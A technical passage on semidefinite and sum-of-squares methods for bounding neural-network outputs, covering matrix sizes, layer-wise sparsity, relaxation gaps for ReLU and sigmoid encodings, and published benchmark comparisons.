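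The number of inequalities also matters more at order 2, because the multiplier of each quadratic inequality is now an SOS polynomial of degree two with its own 101 × 101 matrix. Describing 100 tanh neurons by one sector and an output range each takes 300 inequalities, which add 300 such matrices. A second sector for each neuron adds another 100.

### Trading degree for variables

The order must be at least half the highest degree in the constraints. Quadratic constraints work at order 1, while a cubic or quartic constraint needs order 2.

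The quartic encoding of 100 algebraic sigmoids has 100 variables and needs a matrix with at least 5,151 rows. Adding a lifting variable λ for each neuron doubles the number of variables but makes every constraint quadratic, so the smallest possible matrix has only 201 rows. The clipped line can similarly be encoded as a cubic equation at order 2 or as nested ReLUs at order 1, with 201 rows.

If order 2 is needed anyway, perhaps because order 1 gives a poor bound, the encoding with λ has the larger matrix, with C(202, 2) = 20,301 rows, about four times as many as the quartic encoding. The algebraic band needs two extra variables per neuron in its quadratic form, so its matrix has 301 rows at order 1 and 45,451 at order 2. Lifting therefore helps most when constant multipliers are enough for the proof.

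### Weighted sums from a wide layer

So far x has been shorthand for a weighted sum, x = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b, where x₁ to xₘ are the previous layer's outputs. Substituting it into the quartic equation

y²(1 + c²x²) = c²x²

has a price. The square of the sum contains every monomial of degree at most two in m variables, which is C(m + 2, 2) terms. In the equation, these terms occur once on their own and once multiplied by y². If the previous layer has 100 neurons, one equation has 10,302 terms, and a layer of 100 such neurons has over a million.

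A separate variable z for the sum avoids this. Each neuron then has the linear equation z = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b, with 102 terms, and the quartic equation y² + c²y²z² − c²z² = 0, with three. That makes 10,500 terms for the whole layer.

With a dense matrix, the extra variables still increase the size of the SDP. For two layers of 100 neurons, adding a z for each neuron in the second layer raises N from 200 to 300, and the matrix at order 2 grows from 20,301 to 45,451 rows. The new variables help when combined with a method that treats the two equations differently. The quartic equation involves only y and z, so it needs only a tiny matrix, but the linear equation relates z to the whole previous layer.

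Chen and colleagues solve this problem for the related question of how much a small change in a ReLU network's input can change its output. They use order 2 only within small groups of variables and impose the linear equations at order 1. For 80 inputs and one layer of 80 neurons, their formulation has 320 variables. A dense SDP at order 2 would need a matrix with 51,681 rows, while theirs has one matrix with 321 rows and 160 matrices with six rows each.

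The same grouping would work for the algebraic sigmoid, whose quartic equation fits in a six-row matrix for y and z. The resulting bound is valid but can be looser than the full order-2 bound, because the proof no longer includes products of a linear equation and an arbitrary quadratic polynomial.

### Closed loops need every variable twice

In the stability proofs of Detailleur and colleagues, the Lyapunov function V can depend on the state, the hidden neurons' outputs and the control input. The SDP compares V at two successive steps, so it must include all of these variables and every network constraint for both steps, plus the equations x⁺ = F(x, u) that connect the steps.

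With nₓ state variables, n_λ lifting variables and n_u control inputs, this gives N = 2(nₓ + n_λ + n_u) variables. For two states, 100 neurons without extra variables and one control input, N rises from 103 to 206. The matrix grows from 104 to 207 rows at order 1, and from 5,460 to 21,528 at order 2. The number of coefficient equations at order 2 increases about fifteenfold.

Detailleur and colleagues allow V to depend on the neurons because this gives a much larger choice of functions. If V depends only on the state, one can substitute the formula for x⁺ into V(x⁺), which removes the need for a second copy of the network. This again reduces the number of variables but raises the degree. For example, if the dynamics and V are both quadratic, V(x⁺) has degree four.

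This is easier in continuous time, because the rate of change of V(x) is its gradient multiplied by the state's velocity, and both depend only on current values. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022) sets up SOS stability conditions for continuous-time systems and adds the constraints that describe the network. A V that depended on hidden neurons would be harder to handle here, since its rate of change would involve the derivatives of the activation functions.

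Proving stability for only some starting states requires solving more than one optimisation problem. The procedure that Detailleur and colleagues set out to improve first finds V on a chosen region, then searches for the largest set V ≤ γ inside that region. The second problem needs only one copy of the variables, but the unknown γ multiplies an unknown SOS polynomial, so one has to fix that polynomial in advance or solve the SDP repeatedly for different values of γ.

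### Splitting the matrix by layers

The sizes above assume that every variable may interact with every other. In a feedforward network, each layer's constraints contain only the outputs of that layer and the one before it, which allows much smaller matrices.

A small polynomial illustrates the idea:

a² + 2ab + 2b² + 2bc + c² = (a + b)² + (b + c)².

The left-hand side corresponds to a matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1), where the zeros appear because no term contains both a and c. On the right, one square uses only a and b and the other only b and c, so two 2 × 2 matrices can replace the 3 × 3 one. Both include b, so the coefficient 2 of b² is split between them as 1 + 1.

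A graph can show when such a split is possible. It has a dot for each variable and a line joining any two dots whose variables occur in the same constraint. A clique is a set of dots in which every two are joined. The graph is chordal if every loop of four or more dots has a line joining two dots that are not neighbours in the loop. A 1988 theorem shows that a positive semidefinite matrix whose nonzero entries follow a chordal graph is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal clique.

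Each neuron's constraints contain all the outputs of the previous layer, so they join those outputs to one another and to the neuron. This produces a chain of layers in which neighbouring layers form cliques. The chain is chordal, and Newton and Papachristodoulou use this structure to replace the one large matrix with a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers.

A network with ten inputs followed by ten hidden layers of ten neurons each has 110 variables when described without extra variables. Each of the ten pairs of neighbouring layers involves 20 of them.

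| Order | Rows of the single matrix | Rows after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | ten matrices of 21 |
| 2 | 6,216 | ten matrices of 231 |
| 3 | 234,136 | ten matrices of 1,771 |

At order 2, the number of coefficient equations falls from 6,672,876 to 97,251. The solver's linear system also splits into overlapping blocks, one per pair of layers. These blocks take up about 9 gigabytes, compared with 356 terabytes for the dense problem.

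If the neurons are algebraic sigmoids, each with its own λ, every λ appears in the constraints of only one layer. Each group therefore grows to 30 variables, which gives 31 rows at order 1 and 496 at order 2.

Ten more layers now add only ten more matrices of the same size, but widening the layers still makes each matrix much larger. With 20 neurons per layer, each matrix at order 2 has 861 rows instead of 231. With 50 per layer, each pair of layers has 100 variables, and every matrix again has 5,151 rows.

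### What splitting can lose

At order 1 with constant multipliers, splitting does not reduce tightness. The multipliers cannot create products of variables from distant layers, so the matrix has the required zeros and the theorem applies.

At higher orders, the full SDP can use multipliers that combine variables from distant layers. To keep the sparse structure, Newton and Papachristodoulou restrict each multiplier to the variables of its own pair of layers. This restriction rules out some proofs at a given order.

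A second possible loss affects the split itself. Suppose a polynomial p(a, b) + q(b, c) is nonnegative. Proving this with separate matrices requires a polynomial h(b) for which both p + h and q − h are sums of squares. When p = a² − 2ab, the smallest value of p for a given b is −b², so h(b) = b² is just large enough. When p = a⁴ − 4ab, the smallest value is −3|b|^(4/3), which is not a polynomial. Any h must then be larger than necessary for some values of b, and q − h may become negative there. A higher order allows h to follow 3|b|^(4/3) more closely.

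Chen and colleagues note that the sparse bounds still converge to the optimum of the constrained problem as the order increases, under two conditions. First, the variables that each new group shares with all the earlier groups must lie within a single earlier group. A chain of layers satisfies this condition. Second, each group needs a bound on the sum of its squared variables. The outputs of saturating activations are bounded, so their squares have a bounded sum. For example, the squares of 20 outputs between −1 and 1 add up to at most 20.

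Grouping variables that occur together exploits correlative sparsity. Exploiting term sparsity goes further by removing individual monomials, or products of two monomials, that the constraints and the claim do not seem to require. Newton and Papachristodoulou warn that this can be too restrictive, because a proof may need terms that cancel. For example, the squares (1 + xy)² and (x − y)² add up to a polynomial with no xy term. This polynomial is easy to write as a sum of squares without cancellation, as 1 + x² + y² + x²y², but other polynomials are not.

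Slope constraints fit this structure badly. A constraint between two neurons in the same layer involves only one pair of layers, but such constraints did not tighten the bounds in Fazlyab and colleagues' tests. A constraint between neurons in neighbouring layers involves three layers, because the pre-activation of the earlier neuron depends on the layer before it. Including constraints for all pairs of neurons connects every variable to every other, which leaves a single clique.

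Feedback causes a similar problem. The state enters the first layer and appears again with the network's output in the dynamics, so the chain of layers becomes a loop without chords. Adding the state variables to every group restores the chordal structure, and with two states this only enlarges groups of 20 variables to 22. But it works only if V has a compatible structure, for instance if V depends on the state alone. A V that multiplies neurons from distant layers links those layers directly.

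### Memory and time limits

At order 2 without sparsity, the same arithmetic implies that the solver's linear system alone fills 16 gigabytes of memory at about 29 variables and a terabyte at about 51. The increase is small because the number of equations grows like N⁴ and the memory like N⁸. The time to solve the system grows like N¹², so doubling the number of variables takes about 4,000 times as long. Faster hardware therefore changes the limits much less than a better formulation does.

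Published tests are consistent with this, though they date from 2020 to 2023. Newton and Papachristodoulou used a four-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and stopped enlarging the network when a solve took more than 1,000 seconds. With 100 layers, their dense method reached that limit after only two neurons per layer. Their sparse method handled quadratic multipliers for five layers of eight ReLU neurons, but these were too computationally demanding for five layers of 25 sigmoid neurons, so they used constant multipliers instead. Two layers of 25 neurons together have 50 variables and up to 316,251 coefficient equations, which would need about 800 gigabytes of memory unless term sparsity removed many of them.

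Larger networks are tractable if the multipliers stay simple. The earlier version of the paper reports bounds for a sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons, for which the dense method would have been intractable. Chen and colleagues analysed a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons in about three and a half hours on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. A competing method based on linear programming ran out of memory on the same classifier while it was still building the model, before the solver started.

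Other solvers avoid the large linear system by taking many approximate steps that each require little computation. One of these, CDCS, uses the chordal structure and can handle larger problems, but Newton and Papachristodoulou note that its solutions are often less accurate. This is a drawback in verification because the solver's output has to form a valid proof.

In October 2025, Detailleur and colleagues still cited scalability to large networks as a reason for choosing semialgebraic descriptions in stability proofs. The matrix size supports this at order 1, where 1,000 neurons with one λ each need about 4,000 rows, including the doubling for a closed loop. At order 2, the matrix would have about eight million rows, making the problem impractical to solve without sparsity.

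## Does an exact description give an exact answer?

An exact encoding removes the modelling gap, but the relaxation gap may remain and can be large. The earlier network that subtracts one tanh neuron from an identical one is small enough to calculate both gaps by hand. Let the shared input x lie between −2 and 2. The output y₁ − y₂ is still always 0.

### Two neurons that always agree

A solver with no relaxation gap finds the true maximum of y₁ − y₂ over everything the constraints allow. If the constraints treat the neurons separately, y₁ can be at the top of the enclosure while y₂ is at the bottom, so the best bound the solver can prove is the enclosure's greatest height.

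With the global sector constraint and |y| ≤ 1, the output for a positive x can be anything from 0 to the smaller of x and 1. The height of this range reaches 1 at x = 1, so the bound is 1.

The local sector lies between 0.482x and the smaller of x and 0.964. Its height grows until x = 0.964, where the upper edge becomes flat and the height is 0.964 − 0.465, or about 0.50. The algebraic band's height is nearly constant, which gives a bound of about 0.09.

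A slope constraint between the two neurons gives a tighter bound than any of these. For equal inputs it reduces to −(y₁ − y₂)² ≥ 0, so the bound is 0. The constraint isn't an exact description of tanh, though. If the second neuron received x/2 instead of x, the true difference would never exceed 0.30, but the slope constraint alone would allow a difference of 1.

### Constraints that hold only on average

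The order-1 SDP adds a relaxation gap to these figures. The entries of its positive semidefinite matrix are averages of the variables and their products over some collection of points. The SDP therefore enforces each constraint only on average, so individual points may violate it.

For the global sector, the constraints are 4 − x² ≥ 0, 1 − yᵢ² ≥ 0 and yᵢ(x − yᵢ) ≥ 0. Take these two points with equal weight:

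x = 2, y₁ = 1.37, y₂ = −0.37

x = −2, y₁ = 0.37, y₂ = −1.37

Neither point is allowed. At the first, y₁ exceeds 1 and y₂ has the wrong sign. But the averages of x², y₁² and y₂² over the pair are 4, 1 and 1, and both sector products average to 0, so these averages satisfy the SDP's constraints. The difference is 1.73 at both points, so the SDP cannot prove a smaller bound. It does prove √3 ≈ 1.73, with the multiplier √3/24 on the input range and 1/(2√3) on each of the other four constraints.

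The same calculation for the other descriptions gives the following bounds. The band is in its quadratic form, with λ and δ as lifting variables.

| Constraints | Best bound without relaxation | Order-1 SDP |
|---|---|---|
| Global sector, \|y\| ≤ 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Local sector, \|y\| ≤ 0.964 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Algebraic band, \|y\| ≤ 1 | 0.09 | 1.87 |
| Slope constraint between the neurons | 0 | 0 |

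The true value is 0, so the middle column is the modelling gap and the increase to the last column is the relaxation gap. The band has the smallest modelling gap of the three enclosures but the worst order-1 bound. Choosing an enclosure by area alone would be a mistake here.

The slope constraint survives the relaxation because −(y₁ − y₂)² is never positive. Its average can be nonnegative only if the two outputs agree at every point. Written as a proof, for any γ > 0,

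γ − (y₁ − y₂) + (1/4γ)(y₁ − y₂)² = (1/4γ)(y₁ − y₂ − 2γ)².

Proving a bound of 0.001 requires a multiplier of 250, and smaller bounds require larger multipliers. No finite multiplier is enough to prove a bound of 0, so a solver would return a tiny positive number.

### An exact encoding with no finite bound

Now replace tanh with the algebraic sigmoid, with c = 1.171, in its lifted encoding:

λᵢ² − x² = c⁻², yᵢλᵢ = x, λᵢ ≥ 1/c, for i = 1, 2.

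The modelling gap is now zero, because these constraints force y₁ = y₂. Yet the order-1 SDP gives no finite bound.

This is because y₁² appears in none of the constraints, and the only constraint that contains y₁ is y₁λ₁ = x. If its multiplier is t, the terms with y₁ in the attempted proof add up to −(1 + tλ₁)y₁. If λ₁ is fixed at any value that makes the bracket nonzero, the expression falls without limit as y₁ goes to ∞ or −∞, depending on the bracket's sign. It therefore can't be nonnegative everywhere, however large γ is.

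Adding y₁² ≤ 1 and y₂² ≤ 1 fixes this. Both inequalities follow from the encoding, so they remove no point from the exact model, but they limit the averages that were free before. The order-1 bound becomes finite, at 1.84, but interval bound propagation gives the same value because the sigmoid reaches 0.92 at x = 2. The averages can still include points on the wrong branch, such as λ₁ = −1.15, if a point with λ₁ = 2.85 balances them.

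There are two ways to get from 1.84 to the true value. One is to add the slope constraint, which gives 0 at order 1 as it did for tanh. The other is to go to order 2, where the matrix grows from 6 rows to 21. Subtracting the two equations for λ and multiplying by λ₁ − λ₂ gives

(λ₁ − λ₂)²(λ₁ + λ₂) = 0.

Since λ₁ + λ₂ is at least 2/c, it follows that λ₁ = λ₂. The equations y₁λ₁ = x and y₂λ₂ = x also imply

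(y₁ − y₂)²λ₁ = (y₁ − y₂)y₂(λ₂ − λ₁).

The right-hand side is zero, and the left-hand side is at least (y₁ − y₂)²/c, so y₁ = y₂. Every product in this argument has degree three, so these products can be used at order 2 but not at order 1.

### Why an exact model needs bounding constraints

A constraint is redundant if every point that satisfies the others also satisfies it. In an exact model of a sigmoid, every valid range, sector or slope constraint is redundant. Adding them can still tighten the SDP, because an inequality that follows from the others at each point does not always follow from them on average.

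The ReLU example with −10 ≤ x ≤ 1 shows how much one such constraint can do. Constant multipliers proved only y ≤ 1.68 there, and the sharp bound seemed to require polynomial multipliers. But y ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1 together imply y(1 − x) ≥ 0. With this product on the list,

1 − y = (1 − y)² + y(1 − x) − y(y − x),

and constant multipliers suffice.

So it makes sense to include sectors and slope constraints alongside the exact equations instead of treating them as a rival description.

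Some redundant constraints do not tighten the relaxation. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, consider multiplying y − x ≥ 0 by itself. The result is a square, whose average is nonnegative for any positive semidefinite matrix, so the SDP already enforces it. They prove that adding this constraint to the standard SDP for ReLU networks only increases the computation time.

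### What raising the order guarantees

A theorem of Putinar describes what happens as the order grows. Let K be the set of points that satisfy gᵢ ≥ 0 and hⱼ = 0. The theorem assumes the Archimedean condition, which requires that for some number R

R² − (the sum of the squares of all variables) = σ₀ + Σ σᵢgᵢ + Σ tⱼhⱼ,

where the σ's are sums of squares and the t's are any polynomials. This amounts to an algebraic proof that K is bounded. The conclusion is that every polynomial strictly positive on K has an expression of the same form.

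If γ is above the maximum of f on K, then γ − f is strictly positive on K, so some finite order proves the bound γ. The bounds therefore converge to the maximum. *On the complexity of Putinar's Positivstellensatz* (2008) credits Lasserre with first interpreting the theorem this way, and the sequence of SDPs is called Lasserre's hierarchy.

*Convergence rate for linear minimizer-estimators in the moment-sum-of-squares hierarchy* (2025) notes that adding the constraint R² − ‖x‖² ≥ 0 secures the assumption when K lies in a ball of known radius R around the origin. In the two-sigmoid example, the constraints y₁² ≤ 1 and y₂² ≤ 1 already secure it. Adding three times 4 − x² to 1 − y₁² and 1 − y₂², then subtracting the two equations for λ, leaves 15.46 minus the sum of the squares of all five variables. *Optimality Conditions and Finite Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy* (2012) points out that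 the hierarchy may fail to converge without the assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a stability claim over an unbounded state space.

With an exact encoding, K contains only values that the network can produce, so the bounds converge to the true maximum. With sectors, K is the enlarged set, and the bounds converge to the maximum over that set. For two tanh neurons and the global sector, the point x = 1, y₁ = 1, y₂ = 0 satisfies every constraint, so the bound cannot fall below 1 at any order. Raising the order could improve the bound by at most 0.73 for the global sector and by as much as 1.78 for the band.

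To judge whether a higher order is worth trying, one can search for points that satisfy the constraints and give a large output. If the largest output found is close to the SDP's bound, the relaxation gap is small and only better constraints will tighten the bound much. If the solution matrix has rank one, the gap is zero, because the matrix corresponds to a single point that satisfies all the constraints and attains the bound. If that point is off the activation's graph, the remaining error comes from the description.

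The bounds can converge to the exact value without reaching it at any finite order. When γ equals the maximum, γ − f is nonnegative but not strictly positive, so Putinar's theorem no longer applies. For example, no finite order gives the exact minimum of the Motzkin polynomial over the unit ball. *On the Exactness of Sum-of-Squares Approximations* (2022) recalls a theorem of Nie that guarantees some finite order is exact if the Archimedean condition holds and every optimal point meets three further conditions. Roughly, the constraints active at the point must be independent, each active inequality must have a positive multiplier, and the objective must get strictly worse in every direction that the constraints leave open.

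Chen and colleagues add that finite convergence is generic, failing only for special coefficients. Neural networks can have such coefficients. In the two-neuron example every x is optimal, so moving along x does not worsen the objective and the third condition fails. Order 2 is still exact, which shows that Nie's conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

*On the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz and Moment Approximation* (2021) proves bounds, polynomial in the order, on how fast the error shrinks. But a dense SDP for a network of useful size rarely goes beyond order 1, so the tightness of the first SDP matters more in practice.

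### For ReLU the two approaches coincide

For ReLU, the exact encoding and the quadratic constraints are the same. ReLU lies on the boundary of the sector [0, 1], so the sector inequality becomes an equation. Fazlyab and colleagues combine this equation with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, which gives the three constraints of the exact encoding.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) show in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* that the SDP of Fazlyab and colleagues, which searches for multipliers, is the dual of the order-1 SDP relaxation of the exact quadratic problem. The two give the same bound under standard technical conditions, so any error comes from the relaxation.

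Slope constraints between ReLU neurons are redundant in the exact model, which one can see by expanding them:

(yᵢ − yⱼ)((xᵢ − xⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) = yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) + yⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ) + yᵢ(yⱼ − xⱼ) + yⱼ(yᵢ − xᵢ).

The ReLU equations make the first two terms zero, and the last two are products of nonnegative quantities. Requiring each of these products to be nonnegative is therefore at least as tight as the slope constraint.

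### When the order-1 SDP is provably exact

For a single ReLU neuron whose pre-activation ranges over an interval, Azuma and colleagues prove that the order-1 SDP is exact if the interval's midpoint is not negative. This fits the earlier examples, where the bound was exact for the range from −1 to 1 (midpoint 0) but was 1.68 instead of 1 for the range from −10 to 1 (midpoint −4.5).

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For −3 ≤ x ≤ 1, whose midpoint is −1, constant multipliers still prove the sharp upper bound:

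1 − y = ¼(x + 3)(1 − x) + y(x − y) + (½ + ½x − y)².

If the lower end moves below −3, the upper bound is no longer exact.

Azuma and colleagues extend the result to one hidden layer with a box of inputs, provided that each neuron receives only one input, because the problem then splits into a separate problem for each neuron. They also state that the SDP without slope constraints is exact for any single hidden layer if the input set is a ball, but this can't hold in general. In one counterexample, two ReLU neurons with outputs y₁ and y₂ receive the same input x between −2 and 2, which is a ball in one dimension. The points x = 2 and x = −2 have equal weight, y₁ is 2 at the first and 0 at the second, and y₂ is 0 at both. All the constraints hold on average, including y₂ ≥ x, because x averages to 0. The average of y₁ − y₂ is 1, but the true difference is 0. The proof appears to go wrong where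 it treats coefficients that depend on the neurons' outputs as fixed.

In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang studies when the SDP is exact for a different problem. Given an input, he looks for the nearest input whose output lies within a distance ρ of a target. For one ReLU neuron, he gives necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, if the given input is −1 and the target is 1, the SDP is loose when 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1 and exact otherwise. For one hidden layer, he proves exactness under conditions that limit ρ relative to the target and the weights. With several layers, the SDP is usually loose, and he proves it exact only in the trivial case where the given input already meets the target.

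These theorems are all about ReLU, so they are relevant to the clipped line, which is a combination of two ReLUs, but not to tanh or the algebraic sigmoid.

### Cutting the relaxation gap step by step

Ma and Sojoudi start from the requirement that the SDP's matrix have rank one, which the SDP leaves out. In terms of averages, the SDP ensures only that the average of a square is at least the square of the average. The rank-one requirement would make the two equal, so that all the points being averaged coincide.

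The method approximates the missing half by splitting a range into parts. If a quantity s lies between a and b, then (s − a)(b − s) ≥ 0, which limits the average of s² more tightly when a and b are closer together. For the ReLU with −10 ≤ x ≤ 1, splitting the range at −4.5 gives SDP bounds of 0.26 on the left half and 1.08 on the right. The overall bound is the larger of the two, 1.08, compared with 1.68 without splitting. Splitting the range into three equal parts gives exactly 1, the true maximum.

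Splitting many quantities and solving an SDP for every combination of parts would soon become impractical. Ma and Sojoudi instead use a linear program to look for one linear inequality that holds in every part but that the current SDP solution violates. They add it, solve the SDP again and repeat. They choose the quantities to split from the directions in which the current solution most violates the missing half.

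The bound never gets worse from one round to the next, but it is guaranteed to reach the true value only as the numbers of rounds and parts go to infinity. In the worst case, the method takes exponential time.

They tested the new method on ReLU classifiers for the Iris data set, which contains measurements of flowers. With five hidden layers, the ordinary SDP already verified every test case. With ten layers it verified none, while the new method verified 80% using five splitting points. With fifteen layers the ordinary SDP verified none, and the new method verified 60% with five splitting points and 100% with twenty. The five running times they report for the ten-layer network range from 143 to 166 seconds per input, and the linear programs take more than half of that time.

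The paper covers only ReLU networks, but the cuts concern the rank-one condition, which the SDP drops for every quadratic encoding. They would therefore also work, in principle, for the lifted algebraic sigmoid. They could shrink only the relaxation gap for a tanh network described by sectors.

### Completely positive programming

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, by Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, gives an exact convex formulation for ReLU networks. All the difficulty lies in one condition, that a matrix be completely positive. A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of matrices vvᵀ where each vector v has only nonnegative entries. A positive semidefinite matrix is also a sum of matrices vvᵀ, but its vectors may have negative entries.

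To use this, they describe each ReLU neuron by two nonnegative numbers, p = y and n = y − x, with pn = 0. In terms of averages, complete positivity means that p and n are nonnegative at every point of the collection. If the average of pn is zero, then pn is zero at every point, because there are no negative values to cancel positive ones. Each point therefore satisfies the ReLU equation exactly.

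The layer equations need a similar argument. A linear equation that holds on average can still fail at individual points. Requiring the squared equation to hold on average too makes the original hold at every point, because a quantity whose average is b and whose square averages to b² cannot vary. With the linear and squared forms of every equation imposed, the formulation has the same optimum as the original problem.

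This doesn't make verification easy, since optimising over completely positive matrices is intractable in general. The natural SDP relaxation instead requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite with nonnegative entries. This is equivalent to complete positivity for matrices with up to four rows, but weaker for larger ones. The useful constraint y(1 − x) ≥ 0 from the earlier example is one of these nonnegativity conditions, with 1 − x as a slack variable. For the two ReLU neurons that share an input, the relaxation gives the correct difference of 0, because it also requires y₁(y₂ − x) to be nonnegative on average. This excludes the false solution above, which has an average of −2.

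Brown and colleagues tested the relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons. It was often exact, and the median gaps of three published SDPs were orders of magnitude larger. Leaving out the nonnegativity of the entries produced relative errors of at least 243, and leaving out the squared layer equations produced at least 63. The published SDPs also omit some of these constraints, but their errors were much smaller because they include redundant constraints derived from the neurons' ranges. The test networks are tiny, and Brown and colleagues note that the tighter relaxations further up the hierarchy scale poorly.

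The exactness theorem extends to clipped lines written with ReLUs, but not to the algebraic sigmoid, whose equations yλ = x and λ² − x² = c⁻² do not set a product of nonnegative variables to zero. Brown and colleagues point out that their analysis of the squared layer equations also applies to SDPs for activations with no exact encoding.

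## What have tests on output bounds and robustness found?

For a network with more than a few neurons, measurement is the only way to find out how loose the bounds are. Most published measurements for SDP and SOS methods date from 2019 to 2023 and come from small networks with random weights. In these tests, the methods gave much tighter bounds than simple linear methods, but their computing times rose quickly. For larger networks, researchers have since settled on bounding each sigmoid between two straight lines and splitting the input range where the lines are too loose, which takes less computation.

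### How SDP bounds loosen with depth

Fazlyab and colleagues tested their SDP, called DeepSDP, on random ReLU networks with ten inputs, one output and one to five hidden layers. Each input ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, and the task was to find an upper bound on the output. They compared DeepSDP with a linear program, the earlier SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues, and integer programming, which finds the true maximum. The table gives averages over 100 networks for each depth.

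| Hidden layers | True maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier SDP | Linear program | DeepSDP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.3 |
| 3 | unknown | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 |
| 4 | unknown | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 |
| 5 | unknown | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 | 165 |

DeepSDP's bound is about 5% too high with one hidden layer and 24% too high with two. Integer programming took 0.04 seconds for one layer and 26 seconds for two. The comparison has no integer programming results for deeper networks, so their true maximum is unknown, but some of the growth in DeepSDP's bound over the last three rows must come from growth in the true maximum. If the true maximum kept growing at the rate seen between one and two layers, it would reach about 14 at five layers and DeepSDP's bound would be about 15 times too high, though this estimate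 rests on only two data points.

ReLU has an exact quadratic encoding, so all of this error comes from the relaxation. The earlier SDP uses the same encoding, yet DeepSDP's advantage over it grows from 1% for one-layer networks to 18% for five-layer networks.

A second experiment suggests a reason. For networks with two inputs, two outputs and ten neurons per layer, Fazlyab and colleagues enclosed the set of possible outputs in a hexagon, first without slope constraints between pairs of neurons and then with them. Adding the constraints made the hexagon smaller, especially for deep networks. Because these constraints are redundant in an exact ReLU model, they can only have helped by reducing the relaxation gap. The paper shows the improvement only in a plot and doesn't give a number for it.

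DeepSDP also accepts sector constraints for tanh, but every experiment in the paper uses ReLU, so the results give no information about the modelling gap of a sigmoid.

### SOS proofs on random sigmoid and tanh networks

Newton and Papachristodoulou tested sigmoid and tanh networks, describing each neuron by two sectors. They drew the weights at random and let each input range from 0.5 to 1.5. For ReLU, they compared their sparse SOS method with DeepSDP and with LayerSDP, another SDP method that uses the layer structure. For all three activations, they also compared it with DeepPoly and α,β-CROWN, two programs that bound neurons by straight lines. DeepPoly makes a single pass through the network, while α,β-CROWN goes on to improve the lines and can split the problem into parts.

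The accuracy tests used networks with two inputs and two outputs. The table shows the solve times in seconds.

| Network | SOS, quadratic multipliers | SOS, constant multipliers | DeepSDP | LayerSDP | α,β-CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 layers of 8 | 688 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 15.5 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 25 | too expensive | 71.0 | not tested | not tested | 38.9 | 0.05 |
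| Tanh, 12 layers of 5 | 462 | 2.0 | not tested | not tested | 208 | 0.2 |

On the ReLU network, quadratic multipliers gave bounds close to the true output set. Constant multipliers gave the same bounds as DeepSDP and LayerSDP. On the sigmoid and tanh networks, the SOS bounds were tighter than those of α,β-CROWN and DeepPoly. Newton and Papachristodoulou plot the bounds without tabulating them, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

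Tests also measured how solve time grows with network size. As layers were added to ReLU networks with two neurons per layer, α,β-CROWN kept pace with the sparse SOS method until numerical errors stopped α,β-CROWN beyond 400 layers. It was much slower on sigmoid and tanh networks, where it needed more than 1,000 seconds for 100 layers even with only one neuron per layer.

These tests suit the SOS method in several ways. Splitting the matrix by layers works best for narrow, deep networks, and Newton and Papachristodoulou write that they chose such networks partly to highlight this benefit. They ran everything on a four-core processor, although α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors. The networks had random weights, and the 2022 version of the paper leaves real networks to future work.

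That version also includes the largest sigmoid network in these experiments, with ten layers of 50 neurons. It compares the SOS method on this network only with interval bound propagation, a weak baseline. The network's output hardly changed with its input, and the SOS method gave tight bounds that proved this.

### Higher order or better constraints?

The ReLU test isolates the effect of the proof's order by keeping the same exact constraints and changing only the multipliers, from constant to quadratic. This improved the bounds from DeepSDP's level to nearly optimal, but made the solver about 200 times slower.

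The multipliers were constant in the sigmoid test, so the order can't explain the SOS method's lead over the linear methods there. The lead must come from its description of the neurons and from the way an SDP combines them. The description alone makes a considerable difference. For tanh with inputs between −2 and 2, the tightest pair of parallel lines encloses an area of about 1.3 within the output range, compared with 0.35 for the two sectors. The SDP can also use products of different neurons' outputs, which a method based on lines doesn't use. None of the experiments varies one of these factors while keeping the other fixed.

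For tanh, the method had two advantages over the linear methods, two sectors and quadratic multipliers, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Quadratic multipliers could at best have lowered the bound to the maximum over everything the sectors allow. No experiment replaced the two sectors with a tighter description at the same order, so it is unknown how far that maximum lies above the network's true maximum.

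### Two lines for each sigmoid

Methods such as DeepPoly avoid solving an SDP altogether. For each neuron they choose two lines that satisfy

aₗx + bₗ ≤ φ(x) ≤ aᵤx + bᵤ

over the neuron's input range. To bound the output from below, one starts at the last layer and replaces each neuron by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a linear function of the network's input, and its minimum over a box is easy to compute. This explains DeepPoly's times of a fraction of a second.

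It is less obvious which two lines to choose. An example from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, shows that the narrowest enclosure can be the wrong choice. Let x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and let

y₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂), y₂ = σ(x₁ − x₂), output = 7y₂ − y₁.

The claim that the output is always positive is true, because its minimum is about 0.33, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.

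Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2. The tightest parallel lines on this range are 0.204x + 0.472 and 0.204x + 0.527, only 0.055 apart. They give a lower bound of −0.079 on the output, so the proof fails. The tangents to the curve at the two ends of the range are 0.104x + 0.329 and 0.104x + 0.670, which are six times as far apart. Yet they give a lower bound of 0.177 and prove the claim. (Without rounding the slopes, the bound is 0.164.)

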